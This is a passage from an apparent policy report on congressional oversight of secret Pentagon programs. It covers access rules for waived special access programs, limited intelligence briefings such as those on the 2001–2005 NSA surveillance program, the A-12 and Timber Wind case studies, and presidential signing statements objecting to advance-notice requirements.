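| Committee staff | One majority and one minority aide may have access to all of the committee's SAPs | The staff directors and one security manager; anyone else needs approval from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary |
| Members outside those committees | The director of the SAP Central Office may grant access after consulting the chair and ranking member; if either objects, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides | Only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves |
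| Aides to the four party leaders of the House and Senate | Each leader may nominate one aide for access to all SAPs | Unclear |
| Members' personal staff | No access | No access |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Eligible staff, for specific projects, usually after consultation with the committee leaders | No separate rule |

The entry is unclear because two parts of the text conflict. The provision on party leaders' aides refers to "all DoD SAPs", but the general rule limits access to waived ones to the committees' leaders, staff directors and security managers. The general rule probably prevails. The list for waived programs does not include the party leaders themselves, so otherwise an aide to the Speaker of the House could know about a program that the Speaker did not.

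A member may also find it hard to notice that anything is missing. Someone with access to an umbrella automatically gets access to the compartments and sub-compartments beneath it, except waived sub-compartments. A member could attend every hearing on the umbrella and believe the Pentagon had described all of it. Section 7 does not require anyone to mention the omission.

The Pentagon presents the budget justification materials for waived programs only to the staff directors. A professional aide can spend time comparing another SAP's costs this year with last year's promises, but for waived programs that work falls to the staff directors, who also run the rest of the committee's business.

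Even the committee leaders may not be able to keep the papers they receive about a waived program. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program (SAP) Policy* (2010) required everything the Pentagon submitted to Congress about waived SAPs, including annual reports, to stay in the department's custody. Nobody could store a copy elsewhere without approval from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. A chair who wanted to check an official's claim against an earlier report would have had to ask the department for that report. The department's 2024 directive, which replaced the policy, requires the Central Office to keep records of the SAP information it gives Congress. It is unclear whether the committees may now keep their own records.

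GAO's access to waived programs is also uncertain. The general rule on waived SAPs does not list GAO among those with access, so an audit would presumably need special permission from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. An audit would be a natural way for a committee to check a waived program, since GAO's audits in the 1980s exposed faults in special access that the Pentagon had not corrected on its own.

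The public record does not include the number of waived programs or their total cost. "Select" implies that there are few, but it could describe three programs or thirty. The public rules also do not establish whether officials brief the leaders in writing or only orally, how often they brief them, whether a leader may take notes, or how often the Secretary has refused to admit an additional member. Evidence on how such briefings work has to come from a program that became public against the government's wishes.

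### The surveillance program of 2001 to 2005

In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept international communications without a court order when one end was in the United States and the agency believed a party was linked to al-Qaeda. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required a special court to approve such surveillance.

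Unlike a waived SAP, the program ran on presidential authorizations, not a section 119 waiver, and it raised a question about Americans' privacy that a secret aircraft does not. But the members of Congress who were briefed on it were in a similar position. Executive officials selected a few leaders of both parties, decided what to tell them and restricted whom they could consult afterwards. Their experience is relevant to waived SAPs, although the legal dispute over wiretapping mostly is not.

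General Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, and White House officials gave the first briefing on 25 October 2001 to the four leaders of the intelligence committees: Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi from the House, and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby from the Senate. By the NSA's count, its officials gave about 49 briefings to members and staff between that day and 17 January 2007. Only 17 of them took place before *The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005.

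The Congressional Research Service (2019) describes notices to the intelligence committees' leaders as briefings "without any written record or notetaking". According to *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Cumming, 2009), the notices were generally oral, and the committees' staff directors attended some but not all of the briefings.

Jane Harman, who became the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained in 2006 that leaders could not take notes, ask their lawyers for advice or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* relays her complaint, along with a Congressional Research Service finding that the ban on talking to colleagues seems to have been more a convention than a binding rule. Leaders might therefore have defied it, but they would have risked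 being accused of leaking and perhaps being excluded from the next briefing.

### Senator Rockefeller's letter

A letter from Senator Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, is the clearest contemporary evidence of what a leader could do with such a briefing. Rockefeller became vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, its most senior minority post, in January 2003. His staff said he first heard about the surveillance on 17 July that year (UPI, 2005). That day he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney, who had taken part in the meeting, saying he would keep a copy of the letter in a secure place.

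Rockefeller wrote that he was neither a technician nor an attorney. In the longer extract that Media Matters (2006) printed, he cited "my inability to consult staff or counsel on my own". He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities" (CBS News, *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*). The program continued, and he released the letter only in December 2005, after the press had exposed the surveillance.

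Senator Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, disputed this account. In the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*, he said that he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years and called the letter's release "a bit disingenuous". In a statement reported by The Washington Times (2005), he also argued that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive. Rockefeller replied that he had made his concerns known from the first day.

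Roberts had a point. Rockefeller could have demanded that a lawyer join him at the next briefing, or held up something else the White House wanted. A single private letter was a mild response to a program he could not endorse. But most of what a senator can do requires other senators' votes, and Rockefeller could not tell his colleagues why he wanted their votes. His letter has an advantage over most later recollections, because he wrote it before he knew the program would become public.

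Other leaders' accounts are harder to assess. Graham told CBS News he remembered a briefing about technical changes in international surveillance, which seemed "fairly mechanical", and nothing about spying on people inside the United States. Tom Daschle, the former Senate Democratic leader, said the White House had not told him key details about the program's scope. His successor, Harry Reid, said much the same about the one briefing he had received. Pelosi's spokeswoman said Pelosi had raised concerns, including in a classified letter. All four were Democrats speaking during a public scandal and had an obvious interest in distancing themselves from the program, just as the administration had in suggesting that Congress had approved it. A written record would have helped settle whose account was right.

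### What the inspectors general found

A dispute in March 2004 showed how much the leaders depended on whoever briefed them. Justice Department lawyers had concluded that parts of the program lacked legal support, and the department would not certify its renewal. On 10 March, Cheney and other officials called eight congressional leaders to an emergency meeting at the White House to tell them about the impasse. Nobody invited the Justice Department, so the leaders heard only one side of the legal disagreement.

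Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later said that the consensus in the room was to continue. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Daschle publicly denied that there was a consensus. Bush renewed the program the next morning without the department's approval. Several senior officials, including the director of the FBI, then prepared to resign. This pressure from inside the executive branch forced the President to modify some activities and stop others on 17 March.

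Congress later ordered a full review, and the inspectors general of five agencies completed a classified report in 2009. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) eventually released a partly declassified version after *The New York Times* sued. The investigators did not interview the congressional leaders about the 2004 meeting, so they did not resolve the dispute over the supposed consensus.

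The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the White House's tight control of access to the program had undermined the department's legal review. From 2001 until he left in May 2003, John Yoo was the only attorney in the department's Office of Legal Counsel with access. Even his superior did not know that he was writing opinions on the program. Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith gained access after Yoo left. They found that his memoranda did not accurately describe some of the activities and ignored a provision that allowed surveillance without a warrant for only 15 days after a declaration of war. Philbin began taking his concerns to the Attorney General in August 2003, and Goldsmith, who became head of the office that October, later did the same.

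This finding tests the main argument for wider access in a case where the outcome is known, though it does not directly concern Congress. Serious errors remained for almost two years while one lawyer handled the question, but new readers found them within months. If a full-time specialist could make such mistakes without anyone noticing, a senator with no staff in the room was unlikely to do better.

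The inspectors general also reported evidence in the program's favor. The NSA's own inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse, and Hayden said that nobody in Congress had ever suggested the agency should stop. Rockefeller's letter is consistent with that claim, since he declined to endorse the program but did not ask for it to end. The leaders may therefore have stopped short of opposing the program more because they felt unable to judge it than because they approved of it.

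### The Gang of Eight rule

The surveillance briefings resembled a procedure that Congress had designed for covert actions, which are operations where the United States hides its role, such as secret support for a foreign group. Section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code normally requires the President to notify the full intelligence committees of covert actions, but for the most sensitive ones it allows notice to just eight leaders, known as the "Gang of Eight". The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* lists them: the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate.

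The "Gang of Four" includes only the leaders of the intelligence committees. Officials notify them of sensitive intelligence activities that are not covert actions, mainly intelligence collection. Rollins and Lange (2012), in *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*, explain that the practice has no basis in statute and rests on a custom that the committees' leaders generally accepted. The surveillance program began with a briefing of this kind. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Dennis Blair, who became Director of National Intelligence in 2009, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the program had not been a covert action and that the Gang of Eight limits should not have applied to it.

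The Gang of Eight rule requires more of the executive than the section 119 waiver does. The President must personally determine that limited notice is essential to meet "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital U.S. interests" and give the reasons in writing, whereas the Secretary of Defense needs to find only an adverse effect on national security. Under a change Congress made in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2010, the President must also give all members of the intelligence committees access within 180 days or issue a statement explaining why access must remain limited. Knowledge of a waived SAP can be restricted to the same few leaders indefinitely, subject only to the Pentagon's own annual review.

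In other respects the waiver is stronger. Its recipients include the leaders of the Appropriations Committees, who can remove a program's money from a bill, while the Gang of Eight need not include any appropriators. Rollins and Lange note that the covert action law also recognizes the President's constitutional authority to withhold advance notice altogether. Section 119 contains no such provision, although, as explained above, it is disputed whether notice to the leaders alone satisfies its 30-day wait. The Gang of Eight, however, includes the heads of both parties in each chamber, who can move legislation that a committee chair cannot.

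### Whether a few leaders can oversee a program

Supporters of narrow briefings argue that every additional person briefed increases the risk of a leak, and that a leak can kill people. This argument has persuaded both officials and members of Congress. In 1980, President Jimmy Carter did not tell any members of the intelligence committees in advance about his attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Some members sympathized with him, including a senior Republican on the Senate committee, who said, "The more people you tell, the more danger there is of losing life."

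The committee's chairman, Senator Birch Bayh, was furious, but Rollins and Lange recount that he suggested future presidents notify a special group of five or seven members, so that at least somebody in Congress would know. "If oversight is to function better, you first need it to function," he said. Congress created the Gang of Eight procedure later that year. If a president would rather tell no one than tell everyone, a law that allows notice to a few leaders produces more oversight than a stricter law that the president evades. Including both parties also makes it harder for an administration to confide only in its allies.

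Narrow notice is better than none, but the people who receive it may not be able to judge what they hear. Silvestre Reyes, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said that he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings under the Bush administration. "We were at a huge disadvantage," Rollins and Lange quote him as saying, because the officials "called the shots". Including leaders of both parties does little to solve this if neither has the expertise to question a claim. Their attendance may even help the administration, which can later cite the briefings as proof that Congress knew, as Bush and his advisers did in 2005.

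The leaders who learn of a waived SAP are in a better position than Rockefeller was. The Pentagon's rules let them tell their staff directors, who may have followed defense programs for many years. The leaders also control the committees that authorize and fund the Pentagon. But a staff director may not be an engineer or a lawyer, and a leader who wants to consult one needs permission from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, who run the department the leader is overseeing.

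Leaders have not always accepted that arrangement. In the late 1970s, Bayh and the committee's vice chairman, Barry Goldwater, chose to tell the whole committee about some of the matters the President had confided to them and kept others to themselves. Under the 2024 instruction, a chair who wanted to do the same with a waived SAP would first have to ask the Pentagon. Leaders' best bargaining tool is probably money. An Appropriations chair could refuse to fund a program until the Secretary gave an independent expert access to it, without explaining why to anyone who had not been briefed on the program.

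## The A-12 aircraft and the Timber Wind rocket

Members of Congress with full access to a secret program can still misjudge it if the officials who brief them are wrong or withhold information. In 1990 the defense committees knew of the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft and had voted billions of dollars for it, but they did not know that it was failing. Some members and staff knew of Timber Wind, a nuclear-powered rocket, from early on, but the Pentagon's reasons for making it a SAP were weak, and nobody independent appears to have challenged those reasons for more than three years. Both programs began before the notice-and-wait rule took effect, so neither directly tests it. They are better evidence of what Congress does and does not gain by knowing that a program exists.

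### A fixed price for a stealth aircraft

In 1984 the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the Navy to have a replacement for the A-6 Intruder, its all-weather carrier attack aircraft, in service by 1994. The replacement, the A-12, was to be a stealth aircraft. It was a special access program from the beginning, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991).

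McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the contract for full-scale development in January 1988. They agreed to build eight aircraft for flight tests and five airframes for ground tests, with a first flight in June 1990. The target price was $4.379 billion and the ceiling was $4.777 billion. The government and the companies would split costs between those two figures 60–40, and the companies would pay all costs above the ceiling.

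The Navy had insisted on this kind of contract to control costs, but the contract gave the companies a reason to hide bad news. The government paid them in instalments as the work progressed and would reduce the instalments if anyone forecast an overrun.

The work went badly almost from the start. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) reports that the companies had too little experience with the composite materials a stealth airframe needs. They were also rivals for an Air Force fighter contract, and a Pentagon analyst thought each was keeping useful technology from the other. They had allowed nine months to get from design to assembly instead of the usual fourteen. Parts arrived late, and engineers stopped work on some to make them lighter. By January 1991 the aircraft was 8,000 pounds overweight and eighteen months behind schedule.

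### Warnings that went nowhere

Several people inside the Pentagon foresaw the problems. In March and July 1989, a Navy cost analyst told the program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, that the contract could exceed its ceiling by as much as $200 million. Elberfeld reported a lower figure to his superiors. By October, the staff of the comptroller, the Pentagon's budget chief, were forecasting a $500 million overrun and a two-year delay. One of them said the forecast went no further because "no one agreed with us".

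In December 1989, as the threat from the Warsaw Pact receded, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four major aircraft programs, including the A-12. Until then, secrecy had kept the Pentagon's cost management office from seeing the A-12's records. Abba (2026) recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that a colleague in that office gained access on 26 March 1990 and reported the same day that the contract was a disaster. Gary Christle, who ran the office, checked the figures and concluded that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion. Navy officials found his presentation "compelling" but noted that he had only just seen the data.

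John Betti, the under secretary for acquisition, heard the estimate on 4 April, and another official mentioned it in front of Cheney the next day. Betti then telephoned the heads of the two companies. General Dynamics expected to exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million, which it said the companies could absorb, while McDonnell Douglas expected to stay below it. Betti preferred their assurances to Christle's estimate, and later described Christle as "a new kid on the block" on the A-12.

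Cheney testified to Congress about the review on 26 April. He projected a first flight by early 1991 and a development cost within the contract's ceiling, according to GAO testimony to a House subcommittee (Math and Hathaway, 1991, *Information on the A-12 Default Termination*). He cut the planned Navy purchase from 858 aircraft to 620 but kept the program.

Eight days later the companies told Elberfeld that they would very likely exceed the ceiling. His superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, did not want to take the problem to Gerald Cann, the Navy's acquisition chief, without a solution, in case Cann imposed one that Calvert disliked. Calvert had Elberfeld condense the bad news into a two-page paper, later cut to one page, and then told him not to bring it to a meeting with Cann about buying the first six production aircraft. Elberfeld kept quiet at the meeting. The Navy ordered the six aircraft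 on 31 May for almost $1.2 billion. The next day the companies formally admitted that they would miss the schedule, fail some of the specifications and exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb.

The Secretary of the Navy ordered an inquiry led by Chester Paul Beach, the Navy's principal deputy general counsel. The Beach report, completed in November 1990, found that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if officials had used them properly. It faulted Elberfeld's judgment, the oversight of the Naval Air Systems Command and Calvert's failure to inform Cann. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the report also found that senior officials already knew of significant new risks when the Navy ordered the six aircraft. The Navy censured and reassigned two senior officers and forced a third to retire. Betti resigned in December, after the Pentagon's inspector general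 concluded that he should have reconciled Christle's estimate with the Navy's.

How far Cheney was misled is less clear. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the inspector general found Betti had failed to notify him of the $1 billion estimate. Yet Cheney had been in the room when others raised it. His spokesman said the "constant message" to him had been that the Navy had the problems under control. He may well have heard the number without anyone telling him to take it seriously. Either way, Cheney gave the committees a confident forecast that his own staff disagreed with.

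### The cancellation and its cost

Cheney met his advisers on Saturday, 5 January 1991. The Secretary of the Navy wanted to rescue the A-12, but nobody could tell Cheney how much more it would cost. Cheney refused to "ask Congress for more money and bail the contractors out", and on 7 January the Navy terminated the contract for default. GAO found that by then the Navy expected development to cost $7.5 billion and the companies expected $5.4 billion, against the ceiling of less than $4.8 billion. The first flight had slipped to September 1992.

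Congress had appropriated $6.74 billion for the A-12 through fiscal year 1991. Math and Hathaway report that the Navy had spent $2.97 billion of it by late February, including $2.69 billion in payments to the two companies. The Navy had accepted six design and management reviews, which it valued at $1.34 billion, but had not accepted any aircraft. It demanded that the companies repay the remaining $1.35 billion, then agreed the same day to defer repayment while they contested the termination. The Pentagon said immediate repayment could endanger other essential defense programs.

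The companies filed their own $1.4 billion claim, arguing among other things that the Navy had withheld knowledge they needed to do the job. The litigation reached the Supreme Court before the parties settled in 2014. The Navy also needed at least 120 more sets of wings to keep its old A-6s flying, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. About half of that cost resulted from the cancellation.

### How far secrecy was to blame

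Special access damaged the A-12 program. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes of its failure. The program abandoned standard reporting procedures and passed information by word of mouth, and officials who worked for Cheney and the Secretary of the Navy could not get access. Abba writes that his office frequently found cost problems before the military services reported them. It found the A-12's cost problem in a single day. If the office had had access from 1988, it could have warned of the problem long before Cheney testified.

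Secrecy also made the warning easier to dismiss. Betti discounted Christle because he was new to the A-12, but the program's security rules had kept Christle out of it until then.

Ordinary incentives explain more of what happened, however. The Navy's analyst and the comptroller's staff had forecast overruns in 1989, so cleared officials could have known at least some of the bad news months before Christle arrived. Elberfeld softened it, Calvert stopped it from going further, and the companies had an incentive to protect their instalments. None of that required a SAP, and the Pentagon had long had unwelcome surprises on large contracts. Even the $1 billion figure, stated in front of the Secretary of Defense, did not change his testimony three weeks later.

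Most of the evidence comes from the Beach report, which both Abba and the magazine rely on. Christle sat on Beach's team and drafted the report's sections on cost control, so the inquiry was likely to think well of independent cost analysts. But the inspector general, who reviewed the same events separately, considered the report accurate and agreed with all its recommendations. According to Abba, these included fixing any gaps in oversight that security requirements had caused, which suggests that the investigators saw poor management as the main fault and secrecy as a contributing one.

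The A-12 shows that Congress can know a program exists without knowing its condition. The aircraft was the Advanced Tactical Aircraft, one of the three programs for which Congress specifically required regular acquisition reports in 1987. But those reports depended on the Navy's estimates, which were wrong. In December 1990, GAO's *Navy A-12* (1990) recommended that the Secretary of Defense update the program's costs and requirements and periodically give Congress the latest information, even though a reporting law already covered the aircraft.

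Congress reacted quickly once it learned the aircraft's true state. Representative Andy Ireland asked for an inquiry in June 1990. In October Les Aspin, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, asked the inspector general to examine the overruns. On 4 January 1991, three days before the Navy cancelled the aircraft, the inspector general's staff told the Pentagon that they tentatively favored termination. The committees could have obtained an independent review earlier, but until June 1990 they had no reason to think they needed one.

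### A nuclear rocket for missile defense

The Reagan administration created the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), a Pentagon agency, in 1984 to study defenses against ballistic missiles. In 1987 the SDIO began work on a nuclear engine for a rocket that would intercept such missiles. The project, code-named Timber Wind, had a budget of about $139 million between fiscal years 1987 and 1991. It was an unacknowledged special access program, unlike the A-12, which Cheney discussed in testimony.

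The engine depended on a "particle bed" reactor, a design from Brookhaven National Laboratory. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The TIMBER WIND Special Access Program* (1992) describes a core of 37 fuel elements, each holding millions of coated uranium particles less than half a millimetre across. Liquid hydrogen would flow through the particles and turn into very hot gas, which would rush out of the engine and push the rocket forward. Tiny particles have a large surface for their volume, so the hydrogen could carry heat away quickly. SDIO expected the engine to start fast and to produce more thrust for its weight than other nuclear designs.

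Someone with access gave information about Timber Wind to Steven Aftergood, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists who was not authorized to receive it. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* reported the project on their front pages on 3 April 1991. That September, Aftergood wrote to the Pentagon's inspector general with several allegations. He suspected that the Pentagon had made the project a SAP to escape public scrutiny, and he cited press reports that it had briefed only sympathetic congressional staff. The audit began the following month.

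### What Congress knew about Timber Wind

The Pentagon approved Timber Wind as a SAP in November 1987, a few weeks before Congress passed its first law on reporting such programs. The earliest congressional hearing the auditors identified was in the Senate Armed Services Committee on 2 March 1988. The Senate Appropriations Committee held one in June 1989, and the House Appropriations Committee held one in April 1990. The House Armed Services Committee's research subcommittee held a hearing on 18 April 1991, two weeks after the newspaper stories.

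The auditors also rejected the charge that the Pentagon had not kept Congress adequately informed, and found that three professional staff members on the oversight committees had clearance for the program. SDIO claimed that at least three from *each* committee had been briefed.

Aftergood also made a more specific complaint, which is harder to rebut from the audit. He had seen a February 1991 access list of about 1,500 names, only seven of them congressional staff. None of the seven worked for the House Armed Services Committee, which had to authorize the program's funding. The hearing dates are consistent with his account. But the absence of committee staff from the list is weak evidence of what the committee's leaders knew, and the auditors reviewed language about the program in the classified annex to the fiscal year 1991 authorization bill. The committee probably knew of Timber Wind before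 the newspapers did, but it may not have had an aide with the access needed to study it.

Some members of Congress knew about the program and acted on that knowledge. In 1988 Congress directed the Pentagon to have the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, examine the program's technical risks and possible uses. In January 1991 the board recommended ending special access so that the technology, including its risks to health and safety, could be debated openly. It also thought the engine was as promising for NASA's long missions as for missile defense. In May, a month after the press reports, SDIO decided to drop the special controls. The board had already given it a good reason to do so, but the review had taken more than two years, and most of the $139 million had probably been spent by then.

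### Whether special access was justified

In September 1987, SDIO's director gave three reasons in the written justification that Pentagon rules required. He wanted to hide the link between the technology and missile defense, to stop the Soviet Union from copying the engine or preparing countermeasures, and to gain a decisive lead in time.

The auditors found all three weak. SDIO's mission was public, and unclassified studies of the technology dated back to 1956, including one on using this type of reactor for strategic defense. The United States had openly explored nuclear rockets in the 1960s and 1970s. As for the lead, the director expected a working engine within three to five years, while experts thought the technology would take seventeen.

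The auditors' main objection was that nuclear information already had its own protection. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 established a category called Restricted Data, with strict controls run by the Department of Energy, and SDIO had relied on it for a secret X-ray laser. The request for special access did not explain why these controls would be inadequate for Timber Wind. Officials said they had closely discussed the need for special measures at the time, but when the auditors asked for the documents, they learned that none existed.

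The Department of Defense Inspector General called the decision "questionable" and the Pentagon "overly cautious". The audit did not find that officials had originally used secrecy to avoid embarrassment, but it did find that motive after the project moved to the Air Force in October 1991. Officials there refused to connect the project publicly with Timber Wind because of the leak, although the executive order on classification forbade using secrecy to avoid embarrassment.

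The officials involved rejected nearly all of this. SDIO argued that nobody can prove ordinary security inadequate without trying it first, and by then the secret may be out. That is a fair objection to requiring proof, but the rules required only reasons. SDIO also cited the leak to Aftergood as evidence that normal controls would have failed, but the leak happened under special access, so it is at least as good evidence that the stricter controls did not work.

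The deputy under secretary for security policy gave a stronger reply, that the auditors were substituting their 1992 judgment for that of officials who had faced the Soviet Union in 1987, when missile defense was a priority for Soviet spies. Hindsight may well have made the auditors more skeptical of the Soviet threat, but it does not explain the missing paperwork, which the rules had required since 1986.

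The auditors also made mistakes. Their draft suggested that SDIO might have broken the Atomic Energy Act, but they withdrew the charge after SDIO's lawyers replied. They also objected that officials had considered how the Soviet Union might view the project under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because officials may not classify information to conceal a breach of the law. SDIO's lawyers answered that the concern was about anti-satellite weapons, which the treaty did not cover, and that the research complied with the treaty anyway. The lawyers seem to have been right on both points, but neither affects the finding about Restricted Data.

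### Reports after the start and reasons before it

A notice sent 30 days before the A-12 began would have done little to prevent its failure, because in 1984 there was no contract to overrun and the aircraft's problems emerged years later. The committees needed current cost estimates from someone who did not depend on the program's success. An initial notice cannot provide those, and an annual report provides them only if its writers are candid or someone independent checks their figures.

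Advance notice might have made more difference to Timber Wind, because its justification was weak from the start. A committee aide who read the director's three reasons and knew something about nuclear secrecy could have asked about Restricted Data within the month. But the aide would have needed to see those reasons, and a bare notice need not include them. Pentagon officials who were supposed to demand an explanation approved the request without one. The audit that exposed the gap began only after a leak and a letter from an outsider.

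The notice-and-wait rule was in force for one late episode. On 12 November 1991, six weeks after the rule took effect, the Air Force put the engine technology under a "provisional" SAP while it decided how to protect it. The provisional status expired in May 1992, and the Air Force chose not to seek full SAP status. The auditors criticized the provisional SAP as unnecessary and confusing, but they did not examine whether Congress should have received notice. If a SAP starts only with formal approval, the Air Force never had to give the 30 days' notice, even though the technology spent six months under special access controls.

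## President George W. Bush's objections to advance notice

Section 119 has no penalty for starting a SAP without notice, but Congress has attached a similar notice requirement to funding. For most of the 2000s, section 8007 of each year's defense appropriations act barred the Pentagon from spending funds to start a SAP until it had notified the defense committees and waited. President George W. Bush signed six acts with this provision between January 2002 and September 2006. Each time, he claimed in writing that the Constitution might let him go ahead without the notice, a claim President Donald Trump later revived.

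### The funding bar

The wait under section 8007's funding bar could last much longer than the 30 days in section 119. According to Bush's *Defense Bill Signing Statement* (2002), section 8007 released the money only after "30 calendar days of congressional session" had passed. Section 119 also counts days when Congress is not in session.

Suppose the Pentagon sends a notice on the last Monday of July, Congress leaves that Friday for five weeks, and its members then meet four days a week. The wait under section 119 ends in late August, when most members are away. The wait under the funding bar ends in late October if it counts only the days on which Congress meets, or in early October if it also counts weekends while Congress is in session. The longer wait is presumably meant to give the committees time to react before the money is spent, but it also strengthens a president's complaint that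 the wait is unworkable in an emergency.

The bar has more legal force than the rule in section 119. An official who spends money that Congress has made unavailable may violate the Antideficiency Act, which carries criminal penalties for willful violations. However, an appropriations act normally covers only one year's funds, so Congress has to renew the bar each year.

Congress had adopted the bar by fiscal year 2002. Section 119, which dates from 1987, had imposed its own 30-day wait since October 1991. Section 119 came from the defense authorization acts, so the appropriators may have wanted their own condition on the funds they provide. The bar had apparently moved to section 8009 by fiscal year 2008, and it had that number again in the acts for fiscal years 2017 and 2019.

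The wording may have changed too. Trump mentioned 30 days' notice but not days in session when he described the 2019 provision, though a one-sentence summary is weak evidence of a statute's text. Division A of the *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* funds the Pentagon for fiscal year 2026. Congress has regularly repeated the restriction and probably kept it there, but it is uncertain whether the notice period still excludes recesses.

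### The statements of 2002 to 2006

Bush objected in signing statements, the comments that presidents publish when they sign bills. According to Halstead's *Presidential Signing Statements* (2007), written for the Congressional Research Service, presidents use them to interpret a law, object to parts of it on constitutional grounds, and announce that they will administer it according to their own view of their powers. A signing statement does not change the text of the law.

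Bush first objected on 10 January 2002, four months after the September 2001 attacks. He wrote that the President's authority to classify national security information and control access to it comes from the Constitution and needs no grant from Congress. He said the executive branch could usually provide the 30-day notice "as a matter of comity", meaning as a courtesy between branches of government and not as a duty. In wartime, however, a president might have to "promptly establish special access controls" on classified information. The executive branch would therefore read section 8007 in a manner consistent with the President's constitutional authority.

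Bush made a fairly narrow claim about an emergency in which information needed protection in less than 30 days. An example might be a captured enemy codebook, which the military would want to restrict to a few people on the day it arrived.

Nine months later, Bush broadened his objection in *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2003* (Bush, 2002). He objected to section 8007 together with a second provision, which required advance notice of "new start" programs, meaning projects that Congress had not funded before. He dropped the reference to special access controls and wrote that a president might have to "act promptly" while "protecting certain extraordinarily sensitive national security information". Urgency can excuse only a late notice, but information can stay extraordinarily sensitive for years. The new wording could therefore support giving no notice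 at all, although Bush did not go that far.

In *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, Bush (2003) repeated this language and added that the executive would treat the act's references to its classified annex as advisory, because Congress had not made the annex part of the bill it passed and sent to him. He also discouraged Congress from enacting what he called "secret law".

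Bush had a reasonable point about the annex, since the Constitution requires both chambers to pass a law and present it to the President. But if an annex is only advisory, Congress needs a binding rule on secret programs that it can publish. The funding bar is such a rule, because it names no program and reveals nothing classified.

Bush's objections changed little in the remaining statements. In *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2005* (Bush, 2004), he also objected to advance notice of new overseas installations. He repeated all three objections in December 2005, in *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense, Emergency Supplemental Appropriations* (Bush, 2005). In September 2006, *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2007* (Bush, 2006) covered only SAPs and new starts.

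By November 2007, Bush no longer spelled out the argument. In his *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2008* (Bush, 2007), he listed section 8009 among several provisions "identical" to earlier ones and promised to interpret them as he had before. This repetition suggests that White House lawyers were preserving a legal position rather than preparing to use it in a particular case.

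### What the Supreme Court decided in Egan

Bush cited the Supreme Court without naming a case. Trump used an almost identical sentence in 2017, and the Federation of American Scientists (2017) traced that sentence to *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy facility in Washington State that serviced Trident submarines. The Navy denied him a security clearance, citing his criminal record among other things, and then dismissed him because the job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to their dismissal. The Court ruled 5–3 that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance, because the civil service statute did not give it that power.

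The majority opinion uses strong language about the President's authority to control national security information, which it says "flows primarily" from the Constitution and exists apart from any explicit grant by Congress. Bush and Trump both left out "primarily". The opinion also notes that courts have been reluctant to interfere in military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress did so for SAPs in section 8007, which is very specific, but it had provided nothing specific about clearances in Egan's case.

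*Egan* establishes that a president can protect secrets without a statute, but Bush also needed to show that a president can disregard a statute on the subject, which the Court did not decide. Justice Robert Jackson drew this distinction in 1952, in an influential opinion in the case that blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the expressed will of Congress, because he can then rely only on whatever authority the Constitution gives him alone.

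### Control of secrets and control of money

Other authority suggests that the President does not have sole control over classified information. The Federation of American Scientists points to *EPA v. Mink* (1973), in which the Supreme Court wrote that Congress could have required new classification procedures or created its own. It also notes that Congress did create a system for nuclear weapons information in the Atomic Energy Act. It concludes that requiring notice of new SAPs is well within Congress's power.

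The nuclear law is probably the better evidence, since the government has operated under it for decades. The remark in *Mink* was not necessary to the decision, and the Court made it subject to any limits that executive privilege might impose. Executive privilege is the President's claimed right to withhold some information from the other branches, so this exception leaves much of the dispute unresolved.

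Congress has a separate argument based on its power over spending. The Constitution forbids the government to draw money from the Treasury without an appropriation, and nobody doubts that Congress could refuse to fund SAPs altogether. The funding bar also does not require the President to disclose anything. He can keep a planned program secret from Congress as long as he does not spend the year's appropriation on starting it.

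The executive branch responds that Congress cannot use its control over spending to take away a presidential power it could not remove directly. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, took this position in 1996 on a bill that would have denied funds for placing American troops under United Nations command. The office considered the bill an unconstitutional restriction on the Commander in Chief, even though the restriction was written as a spending condition.

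The Bush administration made a similar argument about information on a reported Israeli strike in Syria in September 2007. An intelligence bill would have withheld 70% of one part of the intelligence budget until the full intelligence committees received a briefing on the strike. The White House objected that Congress was using its "power of the purse" to get around the executive's control of extremely sensitive information.

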